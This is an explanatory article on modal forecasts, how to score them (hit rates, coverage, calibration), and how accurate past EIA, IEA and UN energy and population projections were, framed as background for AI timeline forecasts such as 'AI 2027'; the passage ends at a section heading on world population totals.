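# How often past modal technology forecasts came true and what that implies for AI

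## What is a modal forecast, and how can one tell whether it came true?

A modal forecast names the single outcome that its author thinks most likely. The term comes from the statistical mode, the most probable value in a range. Governments, companies and researchers often publish such forecasts, usually under another name. Planners have a base case, with higher and lower alternatives around it. US government energy outlooks had a "Reference case" until 2026, and the United Nations publishes a "medium variant" of the world's future population. The Federal Reserve's *What is the Summary of Economic Projections?* explains that four times a year, the officials who set US interest rates submit the values they consider most likely for growth, unemployment and inflation. In artificial intelligence (AI), the best-known example is "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario set in what its authors saw as a most likely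 year.

Utilities and ministries rely on base-case forecasts when they build plants and schools, so it matters how often those forecasts come true. The hit rate depends partly on how much error a scorer allows. If a planner forecast 100 and the figure turned out to be 108, one scorer will call that a hit and another a miss. It also depends on how likely the forecast outcome was, since even the most likely outcome can be quite unlikely.

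### Mode, median and mean

Statisticians commonly summarize an uncertain quantity with one of three numbers. The mode is the most likely value. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The mean is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. When the distribution is symmetric around a single peak, all three are equal, so it doesn't matter which one a forecaster meant. They differ when the distribution is skewed, with a longer tail on one side. Distributions of arrival times are nearly always skewed, because a future invention cannot arrive before today but has no latest possible date.

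Suppose an engineer's forecast of the wait for a new machine follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The median wait is 4 years and the standard deviation of the logarithm, s, is 0.8, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 1.8 and 8.9 years. The probability density at time t is proportional to (1/t)·exp(−(ln t − ln 4)²/2s²), which peaks at ln t = ln 4 − s². The mode is therefore 4·exp(−s²), or about 2.1 years. The mean is 4·exp(s²/2), or about 5.5 years, because the small chance of a very long wait raises the average. The chance that the machine arrives by the modal date is Φ(−s), or about 21 percent, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x.

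Year by year, her forecast looks like this:

| Arrival in | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 4% |
| Year 2 | 15% |
| Year 3 | 17% |
| Year 4 | 14% |
| Year 5 | 11% |
| Later | 39% |

Year 3 is the most likely year, but the machine has only about a one in six chance of arriving then. If the forecaster says "year 3" and it arrives in year 6, that doesn't show she made a mistake. Even with ten such forecasts, all independent and perfectly judged, there would be about a 16 percent chance that none came true.

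The mode moves earlier as uncertainty grows. If the engineer keeps her median at 4 years but s rises to 1.2, her mode drops to just under one year, and the chance of arrival by then is only 12 percent. A very early "most likely date" can therefore come from someone who is very unsure. The mode also depends on how the forecaster groups the possible outcomes. In two-year blocks, the engineer's original forecast makes years 3 and 4 the most likely, at 31 percent. For outcomes with no natural unit, such as the course of a war or of a policy debate, the forecaster chooses the categories, and a broad category is more likely to be the mode than a narrow one.

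The Bank of England has published an explicitly modal forecast of inflation since the 1990s. In *The Inflation Report projections* (1998), Britton, Fisher and Whitley explained that the Bank's central projection was the single most likely outcome, even if it had only a small chance of matching the eventual figure. They illustrated skew with the windfall payments that customers received in 1997 when several British building societies became banks. The Bank thought people would most likely spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but that if this was wrong, spending was much more likely to be above the forecast than below it. With this kind of skew, the mean lies above the mode, and the median lies between them.

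The mode and the mean can differ enough to change a forecast's message. In August 2024 the Bank of England's modal forecast for inflation was 1.7 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead, while its mean forecast was 2.0 and 1.8 percent, according to MNI's *Skew in the forecasts the most surprising part of today's communication* (2024). The target was 2 percent, so at two years the mean forecast was on target and the modal forecast was below it. ForexLive reported a sharper split in February 2011, when the modal forecast fell below 2 percent in 2012 and the mean stayed above it throughout. The economist Kenneth Wallis objected early on to the Bank's choice of the mode. His *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart* (1999) pointed out that the Bank's aim concerned average inflation over a number of years, which the mode underestimated. He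 added that choosing the mode makes sense only for someone with an "all-or-nothing" attitude to error, who minds a small miss as much as a large one.

Most forecasters never say whether they are giving a mean, a median or a mode. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, tried to infer this from forecast errors. They took nearly 4,000 answers to a New York Federal Reserve survey that asked people what they believed they would earn in four months, and tested whether the errors fit rational means, medians or modes. The answers passed only as modes, so these people were apparently giving the figure they thought most likely. The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of US output passed only as means, which is consistent with the econometric models behind them. So two people with the same beliefs can honestly give different answers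 to "what do you expect?"

Some published forecasts mix different kinds of average, so they are not strictly modal. FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026) explains that each participating US rate-setter submits a most likely value and the committee publishes the median. Organizers of Delphi studies, which poll experts in repeated anonymous rounds, seek the "most probable future" but report the median reply. The medium scenario in the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) combines mean fertility and mortality with median migration.

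Comparing a mode with a median can make a forecaster seem to have changed her mind when she hasn't. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the modal year, when a milestone is most likely to arrive, from the median date, by which it has a 50 percent chance of having arrived. The post criticizes several newspapers for comparing the group's old mode with its new median. In the engineer's case, that comparison would show a slip of nearly two years even though her beliefs had not changed.

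### Projections and forecasts

Many official base cases are labeled projections. A projection calculates what follows if stated assumptions hold, for instance that laws stay as they are or that birth rates follow a certain path. It can miss the outcome badly and still contain no error, as long as the arithmetic is right. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, has taken this position for years. EIA (2016) told readers that its outlook was a projection and that the Reference case was not meant as the most likely future. People kept reading it as the most likely future, and in the *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) EIA renamed the case "Counterfactual Baseline", explaining that it serves as an experimental control for the other cases.

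Demographers have argued over the same disclaimer for much longer, and some of them reject it. Ahlburg and Lutz (1999) granted in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on population forecasting, that a projection is correct by definition unless someone miscalculates. But a demographer publishes only a few of the many projections she could compute and puts one of them in the middle, and they asked what reason she could have for choosing that one other than thinking it the most likely. Harold Dorn had made the same point in 1950. Keyfitz (1982) argued in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?* that official agencies protect themselves with the word "projection", which makes users responsible for treating the number as a forecast. He also doubted that the label was accurate, because the agencies often stated their assumptions vaguely or not at all, and never supplied enough data for anyone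 to recompute the published figures.

This argument is stronger for population than for energy. A demographer's middle path for fertility is a judgment about what fertility will do, but hardly anyone at the energy agency can believe that no energy law will change for 25 years. The agency uses that assumption in its central case so that it can measure the effect of each change against a fixed background. Even so, users need a number to plan with, and they will take the middle one. It is fair to ask how far that number was from the outcome, but less fair to call the gap a failure of foresight without looking at the assumptions.

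One can check a conditional forecast by splitting its error in two. The scorer reruns the model with the assumptions replaced by what actually happened. Whatever error disappears came from the assumptions, and the rest came from the model or the forecaster's judgment. The Bank of England did roughly this for its worst recent miss, the surge in British inflation that peaked at the end of 2022. In his speech *Central reservations* (2026), Alan Taylor, one of the Bank's rate-setters, reports that much of the peak error came from the path for energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine and from other global factors. He thinks it odd to call such a miss a failure, since every conditional forecast is a "what-if". That is a reasonable defense of the Bank's model, but it is less help to a firm that set its prices by the forecast, which needed to know actual inflation, not inflation conditional on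 an energy price that never came about. In April 2026, facing another energy and geopolitical upheaval, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast.

### Three ways of keeping score

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), written by a committee advising the US government, judges a technology forecast by its effect on decisions rather than its accuracy. A forecast succeeds if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. An agency could judge its own forecasts that way, but someone deciding how far to believe the next modal forecast needs to know how often earlier ones came true. Three tests can give different kinds of answer: a hit rate under a tolerance, the coverage of a published range, and calibration against a stated probability.

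The hit rate is the share of forecasts that fall within a chosen distance of the outcome, called the tolerance. If errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ, the hit rate at tolerance t is the share of the curve between −t and +t, which equals 2Φ(t/σ) − 1. When σ is 15 percent, the hit rate is 26 percent at a tolerance of 5 percent and 50 percent at a tolerance of 10 percent.

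| Typical error (σ) | Hits within 5% | Hits within 10% | Hits within 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 68% | 95% | over 99% |
| 15% | 26% | 50% | 82% |
| 30% | 13% | 26% | 50% |

In the middle row, the same set of forecasts is right a quarter of the time, half the time or four times out of five, depending on the tolerance. None of these is the true hit rate. Each column shows the effect of the horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Errors usually grow with the horizon, so a tolerance that suits a two-year forecast will count nearly every twenty-year forecast as wrong. A hit rate therefore means little without the tolerance and horizon beside it.

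A hit rate can also hide a consistent bias. If forecasts with a 15 percent spread also come out 10 percent too high on average, the hit rate at a tolerance of 10 percent falls only from 50 to 41 percent. A planner could correct for that bias if she knew about it, so the average signed error belongs next to the hit rate.

The form of the tolerance matters as much as its size. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed that a forecaster who wants to do well under a hit-or-miss rule should report the midpoint of whichever window of the permitted width holds the most probability. His *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) cites medical researchers who proposed counting a predicted survival time as accurate if the patient lived between half and twice as long. For the engineer's machine, the choice of rule determines whether the mode or the median is more likely to count as a hit, even though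 her beliefs stay the same. If a hit means arriving within one year of the forecast date, her modal forecast of 2.1 years has a 32 percent chance and her median of 4 years has 25 percent. If a hit means arriving within a factor of two, the median has a 61 percent chance and the mode 48.

Scorers often avoid choosing a tolerance by averaging the errors, but they run into the same difficulty, because the ranking of forecasts can depend on how they measure error. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price by three imaginary forecasters. A statistician knew exactly how the price was generated and always gave the correct mean, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, but the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 to her 0.97. Her average absolute percentage error, which divides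 each miss by the outcome, was about eighteen times the pessimist's, because a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100 percent, while one that is too high can be off by thousands of percent. Businesses widely use percentage error, which favors low forecasts when the quantities are very uncertain.

Forecasters minimize their expected squared error by truthfully reporting their mean, and their expected absolute error by truthfully reporting their median. No error measure does the same in general for the mode of a continuous quantity, as Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, drawing on proofs from the 2010s. The best available substitute is the hit-or-miss rule with a tolerance that shrinks toward zero, but a smaller tolerance produces fewer hits, so it takes more forecasts to learn anything. Anyone scoring modal forecasts therefore has to use a tolerance and report it.

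Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's published range, avoids some of this because it tests a range instead of a point. Before 1996 the Bank of England drew a shaded band around its inflation forecast, as wide on each side as the average size of its errors over the previous ten years. Britton and colleagues wrote that inflation should normally land inside the band just over half the time. The tolerance formula gives a similar figure of about 58 percent, or 2Φ(0.8) − 1, because the average miss is about 0.8σ when errors follow a bell curve. Many readers nevertheless took the edges of the band for upper and lower limits. The "fan chart" that replaced it is shaded in steps of 10 percentage points out to 90 percent. By the Bank's own account, the outcome should fall outside the darkest strip, which contains the central projection, nine times in ten.

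To measure coverage, the scorer counts how many ranges contained the outcome. If a forecaster published twenty ranges, each with a stated 80 percent chance of containing the outcome, about sixteen should have done so. Chance alone typically moves that count by nearly two either way, so fourteen would be only weak evidence of poor calibration. Forecasts for the same date also tend to fail together. Every inflation forecast made in 2021 for late 2022 ran into the same energy shock, so a dozen such misses amount to something closer to one. The scorer also has to check the width of the ranges, since a forecaster can cover every outcome by drawing enormous ones. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) examined both coverage and width in comparing the Bank's fan charts with its own estimates, and found the inflation ranges relatively well calibrated and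 the economic growth ranges less so.

Coverage can test a forecast range only if the range has a stated probability, and for a long time most ranges had none. Keyfitz complained that population agencies published high and low variants without saying whether the chance of landing between them was 50 percent or 99.9 percent, so the variants added little to the middle one. The UN now publishes 80 and 95 percent intervals alongside its medium scenario, and these can be checked against later outcomes.

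Calibration is the broadest of the three tests. It is the agreement between a forecaster's stated confidence, meaning the probability they attach to an outcome, and how often such forecasts come true. About seven in ten of the claims that someone gave a 70 percent chance should have happened. This is the fairest test for modal forecasts because it allows for the most likely outcome being improbable. The engineer who gives year 3 a 17 percent chance is well calibrated if about one in six forecasts of that kind come true, and underconfident if half of them do.

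Most base cases cannot be tested for calibration because they carry no probability. Suppose that 30 percent of an agency's central forecasts came true within some reasonable tolerance. The forecasters were perfectly calibrated if they were 30 percent sure of each forecast and badly overconfident if they were 90 percent sure, but the forecasts alone do not show how sure they were. A scorer can still compare the hit rate with the confidence that readers seem to have placed in the forecasts, or look elsewhere in the document for a range or a remark about likelihood, but either way she partly supplies the probability she is testing. The hit rate itself requires no such guesswork, and the next reader can use it in place of the missing probability.

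### Vague claims and remembered ones

All of these tests assume that someone can say what the forecast was and whether it happened. A population forecast can be checked against the census. Keyfitz contrasted this with the grand theories of social change. Before asking whether Max Weber's account of bureaucracy or Karl Marx's of class struggle came true, one would have to settle what either man had predicted, and then what had happened. Technology forecasts fall between the two. Someone defending a forecast that a device will be "in widespread use" can count almost any outcome as a success if allowed to define "widespread" afterwards.

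A forecast's level of confidence may also be vague. In *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations and wrote that for each one "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of its arrival by the end of the century. They added that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. The charitable foundation Open Philanthropy (2017) noted that about 45 percent came true. If Kahn and Wiener meant that 90 to 95 of the 100 would happen, they were far too confident. But they might have meant only that respectable experts could be found to argue for each one, in which case the 45 percent figure doesn't show that they were wrong.

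Scorers can at least record how much interpretation it took to extract something measurable from each forecast, as Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) did in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. If a study's hit rate is much higher among the forecasts that needed the most interpretation, the scorer's generosity is a likely reason. Forecasts about the distant future, like vague ones, are hard to score. In *futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of well-known futurists and found that most of those by the designer Jacque Fresco lay too far ahead to judge. Dropping such claims is reasonable, but it leaves only the forecaster's short-range claims, which may well be his more accurate ones.

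Selective memory also distorts the record. Suppose 1,000 people each make a bold forecast with a 5 percent chance of coming true. About 50 will be right. If later writers remember half of the correct forecasts and one in fifty of the wrong ones, the surviving collection will have 25 correct forecasts and 19 wrong ones, a success rate above 50 percent instead of 5 percent. Collections of famous blunders have the opposite bias because their compilers include only wrong forecasts. We can't use either kind of collection to estimate how often predictions come true.

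The remedy is to collect forecasts by a rule that ignores how they turned out, and then score every one. Keyfitz had assembled 1,000 population forecasts and compared each with what followed. Doing this for long-range technology forecasts is hard. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes Open Philanthropy's search for systematic evaluations of large collections, which found only a few, all with serious limitations. Open Philanthropy then commissioned a new evaluation, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which aimed to verify at least 400 forecasts and test whether method, time frame or subject affected their accuracy. Open Philanthropy found those results difficult to learn from as well, partly because many of the original forecasters had stated their claims imprecisely.

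## How often did official energy forecasts come true?

Energy is one of the few fields in which a forecasting agency regularly checks its past forecasts in public. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) projects American energy production, use and prices decades ahead in its *Annual Energy Outlook*, and later publishes reviews comparing its old Reference cases with what happened. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a similar outlook for the whole world, which outside researchers have scored. Both agencies forecast total energy use fairly accurately but were much less accurate about which fuels would supply it.

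### EIA's reviews of its own projections

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) covers Reference cases published since 1994 and outcomes through 2021. For each past year, EIA averaged the size of the percentage errors across all the outlooks that had projected that year, ignoring whether they were too high or too low. It also calculated the share of projections that were too high, which would be about half if the projections were unbiased.

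| Quantity | Average miss | Projections that were too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% |
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81% |
| Natural gas production | 11.3% | 39% |
| Crude oil production | 19.4% | 32% |
| Gas-fired generation | 19.8% | 8% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16% |
| Coal use | 36.0% | 80% |
| Crude oil price, after inflation | 45.6% | 33% |
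| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% |
| Coal-fired generation | 48.8% | 98% |
| Petroleum net imports | 487.5% | 74% |

EIA says its forecasts of energy use did well because appliances, cars and industrial equipment are expensive and last a long time, so demand changes slowly. Prices and trade can change much faster.

EIA doesn't publish a hit rate, but it can be roughly estimated from the average error. If errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, the 9.2 percent average error for total energy use implies a standard deviation of about 11.5 percent, which would put about 61 percent of projections within 10 percent of the outcome and about a third within 5 percent. The corresponding figures are 72 and 41 percent for electricity sales, and 32 and 16 percent for crude oil production. These estimates could be off by several points because real errors were lopsided and included more extreme values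 than a bell curve would produce. They also count a projection for next year the same as one for twenty years ahead.

The largest number in the table is partly an artifact of dividing by a number close to zero. Net imports are imports minus exports, and the US figure shrank toward zero, then turned negative when the country became a net exporter in late 2019. A projection of 5 million barrels a day is 900 percent too high if the actual figure is half a million, but the same gap of 4.5 million barrels is a 45 percent miss if the actual figure is 10 million. Still, every Reference case from the 1998 outlook to the 2018 outlook wrongly projected that the United States would be a net importer in 2020. That makes 21 wrong yes-or-no forecasts in a row, the last about two years before the country became a net exporter.

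Percentages mislead in a different way for coal and solar power, whose average percentage errors are nearly the same. EIA was off by 513 billion kilowatt-hours on coal and 38 billion on solar. Relative to EIA's projections, though, solar was the bigger surprise. A projection 46 percent too low, as for solar, means the outcome was nearly twice the projection, while one 49 percent too high, as for coal, means the outcome was two-thirds of it.

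According to one sentence in the review, EIA's projections of gas-fired generation were about 20 percent above the actual figures, but this is almost certainly a mistake. In EIA's own table, only 8 percent of those projections were too high, and elsewhere in the review gas is among the sources that EIA mostly underestimated. Generation from all sources also has to add up to demand, so if EIA projected far too much coal power, it had to project too little of something else. Its errors on gas (281 billion kilowatt-hours), wind (74 billion) and solar were mostly underestimates. Errors like these largely cancel in the total, which helps explain why EIA's projections were much more accurate for total generation than for individual sources.

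Across the whole review, EIA overestimated 20 of 31 measures more often than it underestimated them. That suggests a tendency to overestimate, but the 31 measures are far from independent. Four of them are prices that EIA counted twice, with and without inflation, and several others are parts of total energy use. EIA cautions that only formal statistical tests could confirm a bias.

### Unchanged laws, shale gas and cheap renewables

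EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) replaced the earlier tables of average errors with charts comparing old projections with outcomes, and gave reasons for the misses. The first is that the Reference case assumes current laws stay unchanged, so temporary measures end on schedule even when Congress has renewed them before.

This assumption tends to make EIA overstate how much energy the economy needs per dollar of output, because new laws and rules, such as appliance standards, fuel economy standards and building codes, have mostly reduced energy use. In the 2022 review, EIA had overstated it 96 percent of the time. EIA also projected too little wind and solar power, because it assumed that their tax credits would expire and Congress repeatedly extended them. Falling equipment costs, better-performing plants and state renewable energy requirements made these underestimates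 larger.

EIA's errors on shale gas had little to do with its assumption about laws. From about 2008, drillers cut costs with longer horizontal wells and better hydraulic fracturing, the technique of cracking rock with high-pressure fluid. Gas production rose faster than EIA had projected, cheap gas displaced coal in power stations, and gas imports fell. The same techniques had a similar effect on oil production in the early 2010s. EIA's most optimistic published case assumed plentiful oil and gas and faster technical progress, but in some years actual gas production exceeded even that case's projection.

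After the 2008 financial crisis, the economy also grew more slowly than EIA had assumed, and the pandemic later cut travel. But electricity prices stayed near the projections through 2025, partly because gas and renewable power cost less than EIA had expected, which offset unexpected increases in capital and compliance costs. A scorer who allows a margin of error would count this as a hit, though EIA had been wrong about some of the things that determine the price.

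EIA compared its projections with outcomes but did not rerun its model with the laws that actually passed, so its reviews don't show how much of the total error came from assuming that laws would not change. That assumption clearly explains some of the misses on energy intensity and renewables, but very little of the error on the shale boom.

### Turning past errors into a range

Past errors can also be used to put a range around a forecast that was published without one. The US National Hurricane Center uses this method to draw the "cone of uncertainty" around a storm's predicted track. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (2017), Kaack, Apt and colleagues tried it on 18 quantities in EIA's outlooks, including oil and gas production, electricity sales and coal prices. They treated the Reference case as a best-estimate forecast, while noting that EIA did not intend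 it as one.

They computed the error of each old projection as ŷ/y − 1, where ŷ is the projection and y the outcome. For prices, which can triple but cannot fall by more than 100 percent, they used the logarithm of ŷ/y instead to make the errors more symmetric. They then grouped the errors by horizon, up to twelve years. There were 31 errors for each of the shortest horizons but only 19 at twelve years.

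The next step is to assume that a new projection will miss by about as much as old ones did at the same horizon. Suppose EIA projects a value of 100 for five years from now, and the errors of its earlier five-year projections had a standard deviation of 10 percent. If the errors follow a bell curve, 80 percent of them fall within about 12.8 percent of zero. Dividing 100 by 1.128 and by 0.872 gives an 80 percent interval of 89 to 115.

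Kaack and colleagues compared four versions of the method. The original, from 1971, places the past errors around the new projection unchanged. If old projections were typically 5 percent too high, the middle of the new range moves down to correct for that. A second version subtracts the typical error first, so the Reference case stays in the middle. A third replaces the individual errors with a bell curve of the same standard deviation, centered on the Reference case. The fourth bases its spread on how much the quantity itself changed in the past over the same number of years, instead of on past forecast errors.

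To find out which version worked, they fitted each one to the record up to 2002 and then tested it on the outlooks of 2003 to 2014. They left out 2009 because EIA revised that year's Reference case but not its side cases. This was an out-of-sample test, meaning that the outcomes used for scoring were not used to build the ranges.

They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards a range for being both accurate and narrow. For an outcome y it equals E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where E means the average and X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the second offsets part of the penalty for a spread-out forecast. Lower scores are better, and forecasters do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe. For a single-number forecast the second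 term is zero, so the score is the size of the miss. A range scores worse than a single number when the central number is exactly right, but better when it is far enough off. If the outcome is 100, a single-number forecast of 100 scores zero, while a bell curve centered on 100 with a standard deviation of 10 scores about 2.3. If the outcome is 110, the single number scores 10 and the bell curve about 6.

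The bell curve with the same spread as past errors came first on 9 of the 18 quantities and first or second on 14. For every quantity, at least one of the four methods beat the range between EIA's own highest and lowest side cases.

On average, only 14 percent of the actual values fell between the lowest and highest cases. EIA had never attached a probability to this range. It designed the side cases to show how the results respond to changes in a few inputs, such as the oil price or economic growth, but in reality many inputs change at once. In the early years, the side cases often stay close to the Reference case. The width of the range also varied from one outlook to the next, partly depending on how many side cases EIA published.

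For 10 of the 18 quantities, the Reference case from EIA's large model was also less accurate in the test period than a forecast of no change from the latest figure. The comparison favors the no-change forecast because several long trends happened to flatten out in that period. American electricity sales, for instance, stopped growing after decades of growth, while EIA was still projecting growth. In a decade of steady growth, the no-change forecast would have been less accurate than the Reference case. A straight line through the last seven years of data beat the Reference case convincingly on eight quantities, but Kaack and colleagues had picked the seven-year window because it worked best in that period. So these results don't give planners a better method.

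Although EIA's Reference case forecasts were often too high, subtracting the usual error made them less accurate for most quantities. The correction helped only with coal production and residential energy use. The direction of the errors changed over time. EIA badly underestimated electricity sales in the 1990s and later overestimated them, and its coal price projections were too high for a long stretch and then too low. A correction based on one period therefore pushed the forecast the wrong way in the next. The size of past errors was a much better guide to future errors than their direction.

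Energy intensity, wind and solar, which were not among the 18 quantities, are an exception. Part of the bias in their forecasts comes from EIA's assumption that laws will not change, and it should last as long as EIA keeps that assumption and governments keep adding energy laws instead of repealing them. Because this bias has a known cause, a planner has some reason to correct for it, and more reason than for an unexplained run of errors in one direction.

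A newer study of EIA's other main publication, the monthly *Short-Term Energy Outlook*, supports this caution. Agovic (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting*, applied the same four methods to the issues from 2004 to 2024, which forecast one to two years ahead, and found that some biases reversed after 2008. She also found that EIA consistently overestimated solar capacity at these short horizons, although it had underestimated solar generation in its long-range outlooks. Correcting the short-range solar forecasts based only on the long-range record would have moved them in the wrong direction.

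### Extreme errors

Kaack and colleagues recommended the bell curve because it was simple and scored well, but they acknowledged that it may understate the chance of very large errors. Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues had studied this problem more than twenty years earlier in *Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (1994). They collected the errors of past forecasts for over 170 energy-producing and energy-consuming sectors of the US economy and found that extreme errors were more common than a bell curve predicts. Under a bell curve, an error of more than three standard deviations should occur only about once in 370 forecasts.

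Triangular distributions did even worse. An analyst who uses one names a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, and the probability falls in a straight line from the most likely value to zero at each end. This is a natural way to put a range around a modal forecast, since experts find three numbers easy to supply, but it treats everything outside the range as impossible, including the outcomes that hurt planners most. Shlyakhter and colleagues proposed a one-parameter formula that analysts could fit to past errors in any field with a forecasting record. Kaack and colleagues later pointed out that Shlyakhter's team had not checked how well the resulting ranges were calibrated.

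The two studies disagree less than they seem to. An average score depends mostly on ordinary years, so a distribution with the wrong tails can still score best, and 19 to 31 errors per horizon are too few to estimate the tails well. Agovic had about 240 monthly issues. In her data, ranges drawn directly from past errors generally did better than the bell curve, especially for volatile prices, and the bell curve consistently gave too little probability to price spikes. For someone buying fuel for next winter, those spikes matter more than the average score.

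### The International Energy Agency

Gabriel Lopez and colleagues at LUT University in Finland compared the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* editions from 1993 to 2022 with what happened. *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (pv magazine, 2025), by Lopez and two co-authors, reports that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but that it badly underestimated renewable electricity, especially solar. In the 2022 edition's most ambitious scenario, which works backward from net-zero emissions in 2050, annual solar installations worldwide peak at 657 gigawatts in 2040. The world installed 593 gigawatts in 2024, according to pv magazine.

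The LUT group has a stake in the argument because its own scenarios have solar supplying 69 percent of the world's primary energy. Roger Pielke Jr. has a different perspective, as a critic of climate scenarios with extreme coal use, but he interprets the same data in much the same way. His *Hits and Misses* (2025) found that the IEA's policy-based scenarios tracked world energy demand well. Demand rose in nearly a straight line, interrupted only by the financial crisis and the pandemic, so simply extending the earlier trend would probably have worked about as well.

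The IEA's coal projections were much less steady. Its 2006 to 2008 editions projected an enormous rise in coal-fired generation, but the agency had cut the projection substantially by 2010 and made further deep cuts between 2020 and 2022. Pielke also notes that nuclear power has trailed all of the IEA's target-based scenarios since 2010, but those scenarios describe what would have to happen to meet a goal, so falling short of one is not a forecasting error.

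Solar is the clearest case of an agency failing to learn from its misses. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021) reports that the IEA repeatedly raised its solar projections over about ten years and still came out too low. Assuming that laws won't change is a weaker excuse for the IEA than for the EIA because, as Jonathan Koomey points out, the IEA's New Policies Scenario in the 2017 and 2018 outlooks renewed policies that were due to expire. He still found the resulting solar projections puzzling, given how mass-produced technologies had developed in the past (*A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook*).

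Mohn (2020), in *The gravity of status quo*, argues that the IEA's outlook has a status quo bias in favor of fossil fuels. The bias could be accidental, since forecasters may be professionally conservative and energy systems do change slowly because power stations last for decades. Other forecasts had a similar bias. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares about 570 scenarios from climate-economy models with newer forecasts and notes that several of the scenarios have less solar capacity in 2040 than is already operating today.

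The IEA's latest outlook came out in November 2026, during the Hormuz crisis, which the agency calls the largest energy shock in history. Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, reports that the main scenarios changed little from the year before. The IEA also added a case in which governments respond more strongly to the crisis and oil and gas decline faster. It is too early to check any of these scenarios against outcomes, and there is some doubt about which one to check. One main scenario includes only policies already in force, another adds firmly developed plans, and the third works backward from a climate target.

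### "Not a forecast"

EIA has made its long-standing disclaimer more cautious. In the 2022 review it described its projections as what it believed "would happen" under specific assumptions, and by the 2026 review it had changed this to what "could happen". Similarly, the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* presents several scenarios and calls none of them a forecast.

This defense is sound for a legislator who only needs a baseline for judging a tax credit, but many people use the numbers to predict what will happen. Kaack and colleagues observe that policy analysts and decision makers often treat projections as forecasts, with little or no discussion of uncertainty. For example, France expanded nuclear power in the 1970s to meet growth in electricity demand that prominent scenarios of the time had projected, according to an argument cited in *A collective blueprint,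 not a crystal ball*.

Even informed readers look for the likely scenario. In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump is frustrated gasoline prices don't mirror oil's decline*, an interviewer describes having thought of the IEA's reference case as the closest approximation to where the world may be headed, but allows that this might be the wrong way to see it. The agency's opponents also read it as a forecast. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Energy Delusions*, a harsh critique of the 2024 outlook, complains that people widely reported the outlook's central conclusion as a credible forecast despite the IEA's own disclaimer. An AFP article, Thomet and Hours (2025), *Renewables outpace fossil fuels despite US policy shift*, says the Trump administration had attacked the IEA over its "oil forecasts".

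EIA's own practice also blurs the distinction between forecasts and projections. For up to two years ahead, it keeps the Reference case consistent with the *Short-Term Energy Outlook*, which it does call a forecast. The curve therefore begins as a forecast and becomes a projection, but the chart doesn't mark where. EIA also calculates its errors from the Reference case, as one would for a best estimate.

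The defense also excuses EIA only for leaving out tax credits that Congress had not yet renewed. It doesn't cover the misses on shale gas, or the side cases that were supposed to explore other possibilities and contained the outcome one time in seven. Kaack and colleagues had recommended that energy agencies publish the standard deviation of their past errors, and in its 2022 review EIA did so for horizons of up to fifteen years, using their method. Whatever EIA calls its Reference case, a planner could use those figures to draw a range around it.

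## How often did population projections come true?

Population forecasters have an advantage over energy forecasters because many of the people they need to count are already alive. The United Nations has published world projections since 1951, and since the late 1950s its medium variant has usually come within a few percent of the eventual total. Projections for single countries have been much less accurate, and projections of births have sometimes been far off.

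### How demographers build a projection

Demographers start with the present population, divided by age and sex. For each future year they make everyone a year older, subtract the deaths they expect at each age, add the babies they expect women of each age to have, and adjust for migration. The total then follows from one equation:

P(t+1) = P(t) + B − D + NM

P(t) is the population at the start of the year, B is births, D is deaths and NM is net migration (immigrants minus emigrants). The UN Population Division has used this "cohort-component" method for its country projections since 1963. The equation is an accounting identity, so demographers must forecast the birth, death and migration rates that go into it.

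Even a large error in projected births affects the projected total population slowly. Suppose a country has 10 million people and 100,000 births a year, but a demographer expects 120,000 births, which is 20 percent too many. Her total will be only 0.2 percent too high after one year and about 2 percent too high after ten. By then, however, her figure for children under ten will be about 20 percent too high, so her projection would be safe to use for planning the water supply but not for planning primary schools.

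The age structure also narrows the range of possible births. Nearly all the women who will have children in the next 15 years are alive today, so a demographer knows roughly how many potential mothers there will be and only has to guess how many children they will have. This advantage fades over longer periods. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review of world population forecasting, cites a World Bank projection that about half the people alive at the time would still be alive in 2050 and make up a third of the population.

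### The world total

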